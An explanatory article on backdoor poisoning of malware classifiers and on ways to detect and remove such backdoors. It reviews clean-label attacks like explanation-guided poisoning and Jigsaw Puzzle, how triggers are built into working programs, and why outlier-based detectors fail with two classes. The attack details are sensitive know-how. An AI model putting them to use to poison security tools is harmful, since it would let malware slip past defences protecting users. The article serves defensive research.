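# Removing backdoors from trained malware classifiers

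## Malware classifiers, backdoors and the task of purification

A malware classifier is a machine-learning model that labels files as harmless or malicious. Antivirus products run these models first, before slower analysis. The models learn from very large collections of labelled files, and an attacker who slips altered files into a collection can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries the attacker's trigger. The trigger is a set of feature values, such as a certain linker version together with a certain number of text strings. The backdoored model classifies malware with the trigger as harmless but gives files without it the usual verdicts, so ordinary tests do not reveal the backdoor.

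Purification means changing the trained model so that the trigger stops working but the model stays accurate on ordinary inputs. Most of the methods come from image recognition. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small images. Programs differ from images, and much of the difference lies in what the classifier receives as input.

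### From a file to a verdict

Dynamic analysis runs a file in a virtual machine and records its behaviour, while static analysis examines the file without running it. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), one of the first studies of backdoors in this setting, focused on static classifiers because many commercial products use them to stop a program before it starts. Some static classifiers take in the raw bytes. Others are feature-based, which means that extraction software reduces the file to a list of numbers, the feature vector, and this vector is the model's only input. Researchers therefore distinguish the feature space, which contains these vectors, from the problem space, which contains the working programs. A trigger that is easy to write into a vector may be hard to build into a program that still runs.

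*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) published what became the standard method for extracting features from Windows programs, along with data from 1.1 million files. Its software collects eight groups of features. Five come from parsing the file's structure: general facts such as its size, the header fields, the functions it imports from system libraries, the functions it exports, and the properties of its sections. The other three, which need no parsing, are a count of each byte value, a histogram that pairs byte values with the randomness of the bytes around them, and statistics about readable text, such as the number of strings that look like web addresses.

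Imported names are hard to encode this way because a program can import any of countless functions, while the model needs a vector of fixed length. EMBER uses feature hashing, in which a mathematical function assigns each name to one of a fixed number of bins. Library names share 256 bins and pairs of library and function share another 1,024, so imports fill 1,280 of the vector's 2,351 positions. Different names can land in the same bin, so a defender who finds a suspicious pattern in these positions can't tell with certainty which names in the program produced it.

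Anderson and Roth trained 100 small decision trees whose combined output is a score, then chose a threshold above which a file is classified as malware. At a threshold of 0.871, the model caught about 93% of the malware in the test set, with a false positive rate (the share of harmless files classified as malware) below 0.1%. Accepting a false positive rate of up to 1% raised detection above 98%. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that runs dozens of antivirus scanners on uploaded files. A file counted as harmless if no scanner flagged it and as malicious if more than 40 did. This rule kept disputed files out of both classes, and Anderson and Roth call the resulting dataset relatively easy.

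*PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presented a purification method for malware classifiers and tested it on neural networks that read these same 2,351 numbers. Version 2 of the EMBER format extended the vector to 2,381 entries, and *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version with 2,568, together with 3.2 million newer files in six formats. The older editions are still used as benchmarks. For instance, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) relies on a classifier trained on the 2018 edition.

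Android apps are usually turned into feature vectors with the method from *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014), which was designed to be light enough to run on a phone. Each feature is a yes-or-no fact about the app, recorded as 1 if the app contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) lists four groups of features that come from the manifest, the file in which an app declares what it needs: hardware, requested permissions, components, and the system events the app listens for. Four more groups come from the code: restricted calls to the operating system, permissions the app actually uses, suspicious calls, and network addresses. *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (2022) gives examples of features such as use of the camera, permission to send text messages, and the notice that the phone has finished starting up.

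Drebin's original classifier is linear, and *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (2018) writes it as $f(x) = w^{\top}x + b$. Each feature present in the app contributes its weight from $w$, the constant $b$ shifts the total, and the app is classified as malware if the result is zero or more. The length of the feature vector $x$ depends on which apps supply the features, because every new network address or component name adds a position. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) reports growth from 535,000 distinct features in the original data to three million in a newer set, and the training data in *DeepTrust* (2025) has 1,461,078. Nearly all the entries for any one app are zero. Each feature is either present or absent, so image methods that depend on small continuous changes to pixel values have no direct counterpart here.

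The apps come from AndroZoo, a growing collection that lists 27,429,858 of them, each of which has been or will be scanned by tens of antivirus products. Purification experiments use a far smaller sample. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) assembled 134,759 harmless apps and 14,775 malicious ones from 400 malware families (groups of related samples) for *Jigsaw Puzzle*, an attack study, and Nguyen and colleagues reused the set. Malware makes up about a tenth of it, compared with half of EMBER's labelled files.

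### How the poison gets in

According to Severi and colleagues, a security company needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs to train a good classifier, and harmless software is especially hard to cover because it is so varied. To get enough samples, companies buy labelled files from shared threat feeds, to which any internet user can submit files. The feed operators run each file through a pool of antivirus engines and attach a label. There are too many files for the companies to check by hand.

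An attacker can thus choose what goes into the feed but cannot control the labels. This leads to clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters training samples but not their labels. The attacker plants the trigger in harmless programs and uploads them. The antivirus engines correctly label them harmless, and a company trains on them. If the attack works, the model learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software, and the attacker then adds the same trigger to malware before releasing it. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, ranges from 0.5% to 5% in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues. EMBER has 600,000 labelled training files, so 0.5% is about 3,000 files.

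Outsiders have planted samples in such feeds. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a case in which researchers at McAfee found many variants of one ransomware family on VirusTotal, all with the same compile time. Someone had produced them with a tool that rewrites code automatically. Some variants would not run, but scanners still assigned them to the family. The case is evidence that outsiders can get manipulated samples into these feeds, but the samples were mutated malware with no hidden trigger, so it is not evidence of a working backdoor.

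A backdoor can also arrive inside a finished model. Nguyen and colleagues write that organisations often acquire pretrained malware detectors from vendors or open repositories. Researchers who study attacks had been more doubtful. Severi and colleagues judged that security companies are too risk-averse to let others control their training, and Yang and colleagues describe public pretrained models as less common among antivirus firms. None of them gives figures. Both views can be true if the buyer is, for example, a bank or a hospital whose supplier trained on a poisoned feed. The supplier and the customer are then both victims, and the customer receives the backdoor without the data that caused it.

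The attacker has two aims, whichever way the backdoor arrives. Let $x$ be a file's feature vector and $y$ its true label, with 0 for harmless and 1 for malicious. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the same file with the trigger added, $f_{cl}$ a classifier trained on clean data and $f_{bd}$ the backdoored one. The attacker wants

$$f_{bd}(x) = f_{cl}(x) \quad \text{for files without the trigger,}$$

$$f_{bd}(\varphi(x)) = 0 \quad \text{for malware, whose true label is } y = 1.$$

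Because of the equality in the first line, testing the model on ordinary files does not reveal the attack. Severi and colleagues also require that $f_{cl}(\varphi(x)) = y$, meaning that a clean model should still recognise the malware with the trigger on it. If it does not, the trigger is a disguise that works on any classifier, and a repair has little to undo. Some published triggers fall well short of this condition.

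For Drebin's yes-or-no features, Yang and colleagues write the triggered vector as $x^* = (1-m)\odot x + m$, where $m$ is a list of zeros and ones and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The trigger switches on every feature where $m$ is 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so it can only add features. Their attack also narrows the second aim to a family-targeted backdoor, which protects a single malware family and leaves other malware detectable.

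### Where a defence can act

A defender can filter the training data, change the training procedure, repair the finished model, or screen incoming files. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) gives Activation Clustering as an example of filtering. This method groups training samples by the internal values they produce in a neural network, in the hope that poisoned samples form a separate cluster. Anti-Backdoor Learning changes the training procedure. It isolates suspicious-looking samples and then applies gradient ascent to them, as *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes. This pushes the model away from what it learned from those samples.

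Repair takes place after training. Fine-Pruning, one of the oldest methods, removes neurons that appear to serve the backdoor. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed work on the finished model, while 33% intervene during training. They regret this imbalance because a defender who waits until training is over has already let the attack succeed.

Screening leaves the model unchanged. STRIP, for instance, alters each incoming input in several ways and checks the model's output for each version. If the model's confidence in its answer stays unusually high throughout, a trigger is probably determining the answer, and STRIP flags the input.

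A buyer without the training data cannot filter it or change how the model was trained. The buyer can still screen input files for triggers, but must screen every file for as long as the model is in service, and any trigger the screen misses can still activate the backdoor. Only repair can give the buyer a model in which the trigger no longer works, and it requires access to the model's weights, the internal numbers set during training. *BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) considers a customer of an online service who can submit inputs and read the answers but has no access to the model's insides. That customer cannot repair the model, and cleaning the inputs is one of the few options left. Users of an antivirus product sold as a sealed program are in much the same position.

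The word "purification" causes confusion because papers use it for different things. *SemPurify* (2026) applies it to methods that strip triggers from input samples or clean a training set, and *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* also refers to data purification. Work on malware classifiers uses the word to mean changing the model.

### What purification requires

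Nguyen and colleagues give a formal definition. It rests on the loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from a given label. A model with weights $\theta_0$ has been through training on clean data $D_c$ and poisoned data $D_{bd}$, and it has a low loss on both of the attacker's aims. Purification fine-tunes this model, meaning that it continues the training briefly, on a small set $D_{ft}$, until the new weights $\theta_T$ satisfy

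$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_c}\, L(f_{\theta_T}(x),\, y) \le \epsilon_c$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{bd}}\, L(f_{\theta_T}(\varphi(x)),\, \tau(y)) \ge \epsilon_{bd}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, and $\tau(y)$ is the label the attacker wants, which is "harmless". The upper bound $\epsilon_c$ is small, so the model must still classify ordinary files correctly. The lower bound $\epsilon_{bd}$ requires the model's output on triggered files to be far from the attacker's label. With only two classes, an output far from "harmless" means "malicious", whereas an image model with ten classes could output a label other than the attacker's that is still wrong. The definition sets no values for the two bounds, so researchers must decide in each experiment how much remaining attack success is acceptable after purification.

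The defender cannot check the second condition because $\varphi$ is unknown. The defender also cannot check the first directly without the original clean data, though accuracy on other trusted files gives a fair estimate. Researchers can measure both because they planted the backdoor themselves, but a real buyer has to trust that the method works as it did in the laboratory.

Nguyen and colleagues assume a defender who can see and change the whole model but does not know the trigger, the poisoning rate or how the backdoor got in. The defender also has no access to the original training procedure or the full training set, perhaps because of a retention or privacy policy. For the repair, the defender has a fine-tuning set, a small set of trusted, labelled samples that includes both harmless and malicious files. The default in their experiments is 10% of the training data, which for EMBER would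 be about 60,000 files, but they also test sets of 1%, which for the Android data is fewer than a thousand apps. In a harsher version of the problem, the defender has no trusted samples.

The weakest of these assumptions is that the fine-tuning set can be trusted. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that defenders collect it from public archives such as AndroZoo and VirusShare, and propose third-party labelling as a safeguard. But a clean-label attacker also uploads files to public collections, and those files are correctly labelled, so a harmless program containing a trigger would pass a label check. Nguyen and colleagues leave the effect of a poisoned fine-tuning set to future work.

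Backdoor removal, detection and trigger recovery are different tasks. Removal produces new weights for the model. Detection, in this sense, produces a judgement on the whole model. MNTD, a detection method that Yang and colleagues tested, trains a second classifier on many clean and backdoored models to tell them apart. Trigger recovery produces a pattern of feature values. Neural Cleanse, a recovery method developed for images, searches for a pattern that pushes inputs of every class towards one label, and treats an unusually small pattern as a likely trigger.

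Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another. Correctly detecting a backdoor gives a buyer reason to distrust the model but does not reveal the trigger. Correctly recovering the trigger is more useful, because the defender can add it to known malware, keep the label "malicious" and retrain the model on those samples. A defender can also attempt removal without doing either, as in the method of Nguyen and colleagues, but may then treat a model that has no backdoor, possibly reducing its accuracy.

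### How experiments score a repair

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test samples that the model classifies correctly. On the AndroZoo sample, a model that labeled every app harmless would reach about 90%, so small differences near the top of the scale matter. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test samples that receive the attacker's chosen label, which for malware is "harmless". A good repair greatly lowers the attack success rate while barely reducing clean accuracy.

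The defense effectiveness rating combines the two in a score from 0 to 1. Nguyen and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta \mathrm{ASR}) - \max(0, \Delta \mathrm{Acc}) + 1}{2}$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{ASR}$ is the fall in attack success rate from before the repair to after it, and $\Delta\mathrm{Acc}$ the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions. The maximum with zero means that a rise in either quantity counts as no change.

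One of their results on the AndroZoo apps, with a family-targeted backdoor and a poisoning rate of 5%, shows the arithmetic. The repair cut the attack success rate from 99.72% to 0.89%, a fall of 0.9883. Clean accuracy went from 98.59% to 96.86%, a fall of 0.0173. The rating is therefore

$$\frac{0.9883 - 0.0173 + 1}{2} = 0.9855.$$

A defender who does nothing scores 0.5, because neither attack success nor accuracy falls, so a rating of 0.6 is poor even though it is above the midpoint of the scale. The formula also weights a percentage point of accuracy the same as a percentage point of attack success, which suits some users of a malware classifier better than others.

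## Attack studies: what a malware backdoor leaves in the model

Some planted backdoors are harder to remove than others. Nguyen and colleagues tested purification against two published attacks, explanation-guided poisoning (Severi and colleagues) and Jigsaw Puzzle (Yang and colleagues). A third attack study, *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), helps explain why malware classifiers learn such backdoors so easily.

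### What the model learns

All three attacks use clean-label poisoning, in which every poisoned file is correctly labeled but the model learns to associate the trigger with the label "harmless". Severi and colleagues describe the poisoned files as a dense cluster in one part of the feature space. Training shifts the boundary between the two classes until the cluster lies on the harmless side, and malware with the trigger then falls on that side too. Ordinary files nearby pull the boundary the other way, so the attack works best where such files are scarce or where the model's confidence was already low.

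Part of the difficulty of removing this association comes from the way training changes weights. In a linear classifier like Drebin's, $f(x) = w^{\top}x + b$, one training step changes the weight of feature $j$ by

$$\Delta w_j = -\eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f} \, x_j$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If no app in the fine-tuning set contains feature $j$, then $x_j$ is always zero and $w_j$ keeps the value that the poisoned data gave it, unless the training also includes a penalty that shrinks all weights. The same is true of the first layer of a neural network that takes in yes-or-no features, although its later layers still change. A trigger made of rare features can therefore survive further training on trusted data. If the trigger consists of common features, fine-tuning does reach their weights, but those features may be real evidence of harmless software, and suppressing them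 can reduce accuracy.

### Explanation-guided poisoning

The attack is named after SHAP, a method that explains a model's output by giving each feature a positive or negative contribution. In a malware classifier, positive contributions push the score towards "malicious" and negative ones towards "harmless". Severi and colleagues used these contributions to find where a model is easy to influence, and compared two kinds of trigger. A low-confidence trigger sets influential features to values that are rare or weak evidence for either class. A blended trigger uses values that already push the score towards "harmless" and occur together in real harmless programs. Hundreds or thousands of clean Windows files may already contain a blended trigger, while a low-confidence trigger with more than three or four features matches no existing file.

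The main experiments used EMBER's Windows files and two models, a set of decision trees and a four-layer neural network. The attack success rates count only malware that the model detected before the attack. When the attacker could change any feature, a trigger of eight features and a poisoning rate of 1% (6,000 files) gave a success rate above 97% on the decision trees. At 0.25% poisoning, more than half of the triggered malware still evaded detection. The neural network was more resistant, and trigger size mattered more than the number of poisoned files. At 1% poisoning, 32 features gave a success rate of about 95%, and 128 features gave over 99%. Clean accuracy on the decision trees fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

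The attack also worked on other file types, though less well. On 10,000 PDF files, it succeeded 79% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1.5%. On the Drebin apps, with a linear classifier and a trigger of 30 features, it succeeded 57% of the time at a poisoning rate of 2%. The attacker did not need access to the victim's model. A trigger computed on the neural network cut the decision trees' detection of triggered malware by about 82 percentage points.

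Severi and colleagues then tried three ways of filtering poisoned files out of the training data. HDBSCAN groups files into dense clusters and discards files from suspiciously tight ones. Spectral signatures scores each file by how far it lies along the main direction of variation in the data, and discards the top 15%. Isolation forest identifies files that are easy to separate from the rest. The filters used only the 32 most important features, because the study assumed the defender knows the attacker will prefer those. The table gives the results for the decision trees, with 6,000 poisoned files among 300,000 harmless ones. The structure of Windows programs limited the attacker to changing 17 features in these runs.

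| Trigger | Filter | Poisoned files removed | Clean harmless files removed | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence | HDBSCAN | 3,372 | 93,430 | 44.2% | 29.5% |
| Low-confidence | Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 44.2% | 33.2% |
| Low-confidence | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 44.2% | 0.8% |
| Blended | HDBSCAN | 1,607 | 115,282 | 16.8% | 15.7% |
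| Blended | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 16.8% | 20.7% |
| Blended | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 16.8% | 16.3% |

Isolation forest removed every file with the low-confidence trigger, but also discarded about 4% of the clean harmless files. When run on all the features instead of the top 32, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files, so its success depended on correctly guessing which features the attacker would use. It missed nearly all the files with the blended trigger. But that trigger got only about a sixth of the malware past the classifier, so at this poisoning rate an attacker could evade the filters only with a much weaker backdoor.

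### Jigsaw Puzzle

Yang and colleagues began with the observation that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's malware but their own. Members of a malware family tend to resemble one another, and Jigsaw Puzzle uses a trigger that completes this shared pattern, as the last piece completes a puzzle. Let $T$ be the family that the attacker wants to protect and $R$ all the remaining malware. With $\varphi(x)$ again standing for the file with the trigger added, the attacker wants

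$$f_{bd}(\varphi(x)) = 0 \quad \text{for } x \in T,$$

$$f_{bd}(\varphi(x)) = 1 \quad \text{for } x \in R.$$

The model therefore has to learn to classify malware as harmless only when it has both the trigger and the family's pattern.

They tested the attack on their AndroZoo apps with a neural network that used the 10,000 most informative features. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, they poisoned about 100 harmless apps. They picked ten families at random, and the triggers had 17 to 47 features.

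| Family | Apps in the family | Success on the family | Success on other malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton | 34 | 97.7% | 18.3% |
| Mobisec | 48 | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Adwo | 60 | 81.0% | 28.2% |
| Youmi | 65 | 80.0% | 47.6% |
| Cussul | 117 | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Anydown | 188 | 95.9% | 14.0% |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 74.2% | 12.3% |
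| Kuguo | 2,845 | 96.8% | 41.2% |

The backdoor worked well for most families, but it was more selective for some than for others. Leadbolt's trigger rarely helped other malware evade detection, while Cussul's let two-thirds of it through. Yang and colleagues found that the common features of Cussul and Tencentprotect are also common in other families, so a selective trigger has little to depend on. The attack was less successful on Airpush, where the apps that were still detected usually had many malicious features, probably too many for a small trigger to outweigh. Adjusting the attack raised its success on Airpush to 90.8%, but also raised its success on other malware from 12.3% to 42.3%.

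The type of model also matters. In a linear classifier, a given trigger adds roughly the same amount to every app's total, so its effect cannot depend on a combination of features. The trigger can favour a family only if that family already lies close to the boundary. Yang and colleagues' results with a support vector machine, the type of model used in Drebin, are consistent with this. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack's success rate on Leadbolt was only 20.2%, and they found that this family lies further from the boundary than Mobisec, where the attack still worked. Raising the poisoning rate to 0.5% increased success on Leadbolt to 75.5%, but the trigger then also protected 45.8% of other malware.

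In one experiment in the 2022 preprint, Yang and colleagues gave the defender about two-thirds of the protected family's apps, without the trigger and correctly labelled as malicious, and included them in training. The attack still succeeded on 88% to 99.6% of triggered apps in the three families they tested. This makes sense because a backdoored model is meant to classify the family as malicious when the trigger is absent, so these samples are consistent with what it has learned. A purifier's trusted samples have the same weakness, and they may include very few apps from the protected family. A random sample of 1,000 apps from this dataset would contain about 0.3 Mobisec apps on average.

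Jigsaw Puzzle also needs little poisoned data. When Yang and colleagues ran explanation-guided poisoning on the same apps at the same 0.1% rate, it succeeded 33.7% of the time. It needed a 4% rate and an 80-feature trigger to reach 89.1%. The detector MNTD recognised this larger attack fairly well but did little better than chance on Jigsaw Puzzle. Its selective trigger still worked on variants of the families from several years after the poisoning.

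### Sparse features and backdoor strength

Tian and colleagues argue that malware classifiers are easy to backdoor because their feature spaces are mostly empty. Many of EMBER's features are counts with a huge range. For example, nearly all programs have only a few writable sections, but a small number have dozens. The model can link a trigger to "harmless" without losing accuracy if almost no ordinary files have the trigger's values. If many ordinary files shared those values, a strong weight on them would cause errors, which training would correct. In Drebin's yes-or-no vectors, the space is mostly empty because many of the features appear in hardly any apps.

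For a similar reason, Tian and colleagues poisoned harmless files that least resembled the rest of their class. A typical harmless program is easy to classify from its ordinary features, so training on it adds little weight to the trigger. When a program is unusual, those features don't account for its label, and the trigger becomes the easiest way to classify it correctly.

With 30 such files in EMBER's training data, a trigger of four features had a success rate of 99.8% against a neural network. In some runs a single poisoned file was enough. On a newer set of Android apps, ten poisoned files and a trigger of 16 features had a success rate of about 95%. The 30-file and ten-file attacks each had a poisoning rate of roughly 0.005%, a hundredth of the lowest rate that Nguyen and colleagues used to test purification. The clean EMBER network detected all the malware carrying these triggers,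 so the poisoning caused the evasion. The blended triggers of Severi and colleagues, by contrast, also got past clean models part of the time.

These results show that more poison does not always make a backdoor stronger, contrary to a common assumption. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, adding more typical harmless files weakened the attack. A backdoor can therefore be strong even at a low poisoning rate, which also makes filtering harder. Isolation forest, which had removed all 6,000 low-confidence files in the earlier study, removed none of the 30 poisoned files here and discarded 6,839 clean ones.

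The proposed remedy is to fill in the empty regions before training. On EMBER, this meant replacing extreme values with a cutoff and merging rare values into neighbouring ones. Clean accuracy stayed at about 99.2%, and even 2,000 poisoned files gave an attack success rate of only 58.5%. The remedy did much less for Android, where features are yes-or-no and have no neighbouring values to merge. The defender can only drop features that few apps contain, and with the rarest gone, 300 poisoned apps still gave a success rate of almost 96%. This compression also requires retraining the classifier on the new features, so it suits developers rather than someone repairing a finished model. Even on the compressed EMBER model, fine-tuning on clean files failed until the defender added a partly recovered trigger to the malware samples.

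Recent attack studies still focus on the same two choices: which trigger values to use and which files to poison. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) treats the choice of values as a separate design question and measures how it affects the attack's strength and the chance that a data filter detects it. *RAMP* (2026) concentrates on which samples to poison, and cites earlier findings that the attack is stronger when the poisoned files are harmless ones that are hard to learn or resemble malware. Both refine clean-label poisoning without changing the basic kind of backdoor. The purification tests of Nguyen and colleagues (2024) predate both studies, so those tests don't show how well a repair would work against these newer attacks.

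### Triggers in working programs

A malware attacker has less freedom in designing a trigger than an image attacker, who can change almost any pixel. Antivirus engines must not flag the harmless programs poisoned with the trigger, and malware containing it must still run and do its damage.

Severi and colleagues set aside most of EMBER's features because they depend on hashing, and it is very hard to work back from a hash bin to a change in the program. That left 35 of the 2,351 features. Some of these depend on each other. For example, adding a writable section also raises the total number of sections. After removing features with such dependencies, they had 17 that their software could set independently. Some values can also be changed in only one direction. A file can usually be made larger without harm, but the attacker can't use a program that is already larger than the trigger requires.

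Restricting the attack to 17 features weakened it. On the decision trees, at a poisoning rate of 1%, the low-confidence trigger succeeded over 97% of the time when the attacker could use any features, and 44% of the time in the filtering tests, which used only the 17. But Severi and colleagues report that doubling the number of poisoned files made the restricted attack about as strong as the unrestricted one. Their modified harmless programs all kept their labels, while 61% to 66% of the successfully modified malware was still malicious when they ran it. In the later study by Tian and colleagues, 169 of 200 modified Windows programs still behaved as before, and all 200 modified Android apps worked in an emulator. Losing this many files is no great obstacle to an attacker who needs only a few poisoned files and can write malware to suit the trigger.

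Android triggers only add features, since removing something could break the app. Severi and colleagues added only hardware and permission entries to the manifest. Yang and colleagues inserted pieces of working code from harmless apps, which let them choose from 2,171 of their 10,000 features. Each piece of code can also add features the attacker did not want, which made the triggers less selective. In working apps, the backdoor stayed specific to the targeted family for six of the ten malware families. For the other four, the trigger still protected at least 90% of the family but also a good deal of other malware.

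The defender can use these constraints to narrow the search for a trigger. Any trigger that a real Windows program can carry probably uses some of EMBER's 35 editable features, so a search can start there. In a linear Android classifier, a trigger that only adds features must rely on features with negative weights, since only those lower the malware score. But features typical of harmless software also have negative weights, so this rule gives candidates and does not identify the trigger. The constraints help less as attackers learn to edit more features. MNTD did well on backdoored EMBER models when Tian and colleagues trained it on the editable features, but it failed on their Android models, where the trigger could come from more than 900 features. Yang and colleagues gave MNTD the exact list of 2,171 features available to their attack, and it still could not tell the backdoored models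 from clean ones.

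## Detection tests and blind challenges

Detection tests are meant to show a buyer whether a malware classifier has a backdoor and needs repair. Researchers developed most of these tests on image models with many classes. Malware classifiers usually have only two, and some of the tests can't work with so few.

A detector gives each model a score, and a high score means that a backdoor is likely. Researchers usually measure a detector's quality by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. AUC depends only on how the detector ranks the models, so even when it is high, the defender still needs another way to choose the score at which to raise the alarm.

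### Three ways to inspect a model

Trigger inversion is another name for trigger recovery. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced it for image models, on the reasoning that a backdoor is a shortcut. A large enough change to an image will make any model give it a chosen label, but if the model has a backdoor for that label, a small change will do. For each label $t$, the defender searches for a mask $m$, which marks the positions to change, and a pattern $\Delta$, which supplies the new values:

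$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x} L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot \Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The sum runs over a set of clean inputs. The first term is small when the altered inputs receive label $t$, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises large masks. If every entry of $\Delta$ is 1, the altered input has the same form as the Android triggers of Yang and colleagues.

The search produces one mask per label, and the defender checks whether any of them is suspiciously small. Let $s_t$ be the size of the mask for label $t$ and $\tilde{s}$ the median size. The anomaly index is

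$$I_t = \frac{|s_t - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{median}_k\,|s_k - \tilde{s}|}$$

The denominator measures how far a typical mask's size is from the median, and the constant 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The test flags a label if its mask is unusually small and has an index above 2. In a sample run on a backdoored classifier of traffic signs, the median size was 64.5 and the denominator was 13.2. One label had a mask of size 16.1, giving an index of about 3.7.

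MNTD, the detector that failed on Jigsaw Puzzle, learns from examples instead. The defender trains many models, some on clean data and others with a wide range of randomly generated backdoors. The defender then runs the same set of inputs through every model and trains another classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs. During this training, the defender also adjusts the inputs to make the two groups' outputs as different as possible. The approach needs enough data to train all the models, and it works best if the generated backdoors resemble the real one.

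A third detector, MM-BD, uses the maximum-margin statistic. Let $g_k(x)$ be the raw score that the model gives class $k$ for input $x$. For each class $c$, the defender estimates

$$M_c = \max_x \Big( g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x) \Big),$$

which is the largest lead that class $c$ can have over its nearest rival on any input, realistic or not. The defender starts from random inputs and adjusts them step by step to widen the lead, so the method needs no clean samples. Backdoor training tends to inflate this lead for the attacker's label. MM-BD therefore fits a distribution to the leads of the other classes and raises the alarm if the largest one is too big to fit. It makes no assumption about the trigger's shape, but it doesn't recover the trigger either.

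### Why two classes defeat an outlier test

Neural Cleanse and MM-BD both look for one class that differs from the rest. In a model that recognizes 43 kinds of traffic sign, the other 42 classes provide a baseline for what is normal. A malware classifier has only two classes, "harmless" and "malicious", so each can be compared only with the other.

For Neural Cleanse the result is easy to work out. Call the two mask sizes $s_0$ and $s_1$. Their median is the midpoint $(s_0+s_1)/2$, and each lies $|s_0-s_1|/2$ away from it. The median of these two equal distances is again $|s_0-s_1|/2$, so for both labels

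$$I = \frac{|s_0-s_1|/2}{1.4826 \cdot |s_0-s_1|/2} = \frac{1}{1.4826} \approx 0.67.$$

Because the sizes cancel, the index is 0.67 whether the masks cover 10 and 12 features or 1 and 10,000, and it can never reach the threshold of 2. (If the two sizes are equal, the index is undefined.) A defender who runs Neural Cleanse on a malware classifier will therefore always conclude that the classifier is clean. MM-BD has a similar problem, because after setting aside the larger lead, the defender has only one value from which to estimate a distribution.

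*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government research programme TrojAI, describes another detector with this weakness. The detector adds up the network's last-layer weights for each label, because a backdoor that works on every class tends to raise the sum for the attacker's label. It then applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the range of all the values. With only two labels, the gap and the range are the same, so the result is always 1.

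The defender could compare the two mask sizes directly instead of using the outlier test, but would need clean models of the same kind to tell how large a difference is normal. Even a clean malware classifier may need a much smaller change in one direction than in the other.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, designed a test for this situation. They assume a defender who has neither the training set nor any clean classifiers for the same task. Their test doesn't compare classes with each other. It uses a statistic called expected transferability, which they compute for each class separately. The defender takes a sample $X$ from the class, finds a small change $v(X)$ that makes the model misclassify it, and applies the same change to another sample $Y$ from that class. The statistic is the probability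 that the change works on $Y$ too:

$$\mathrm{ET} = P\big(f(Y + v(X)) \neq f(Y)\big)$$

In a clean model, a change made for one sample often fails on another, but in a backdoored model the search for such a change tends to find something close to the trigger, which works on nearly every sample. Xiang and colleagues flag a model as backdoored when the probability that a change made for one sample also works on another exceeds one half. They report that the same threshold works across classification tasks, types of attack and inversion methods.

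A linear malware classifier helps explain the threshold. The smallest change that disguises app $X$ lowers its score, $f(X)$, to just below zero. The same change disguises app $Y$ only if $f(Y)$ is no larger than $f(X)$, which happens about half the time for two randomly chosen malicious apps. With yes-or-no features, however, the defender can't make the change exactly as small as needed. If one backdoor feature has a very large negative weight, adding it lowers the score far more than $X$ requires, so it also disguises most other apps and pushes the statistic above one half.

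However, a strong feature of benign software would have the same effect and raise a false alarm. The test can also miss a backdoor that targets one malware family. Two randomly chosen malicious apps will almost never both belong to a family as small as Mobisec, so a trigger that works mainly on this family will hardly change the average. Xiang and colleagues developed the test on images, so its performance on malware classifiers is uncertain.

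Ex-Ray, a method from the TrojAI programme, also examines one pair of classes at a time. It is meant to reduce false alarms from natural triggers, which are ordinary features strong enough to change the model's answer. According to Reese and colleagues, the defender first finds the smallest set of neurons that separates the two classes. If copying these neurons' values from samples of one class to samples of the other swaps the model's answers in both directions, the set captures the natural difference between the classes. The defender then does the same for samples with and without the trigger found by inversion. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger is probably natural.

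Adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25% on image models. In principle, it would also suit a two-class malware classifier. But the blended triggers of Severi and colleagues consist of values found in real harmless programs, so the check could misclassify them as natural.

### Detectors on planted malware backdoors

MNTD avoids the two-class problem because it compares whole models. In tests by Yang and colleagues, its AUC reached 0.919 against explanation-guided poisoning but never exceeded 0.557 against Jigsaw Puzzle.

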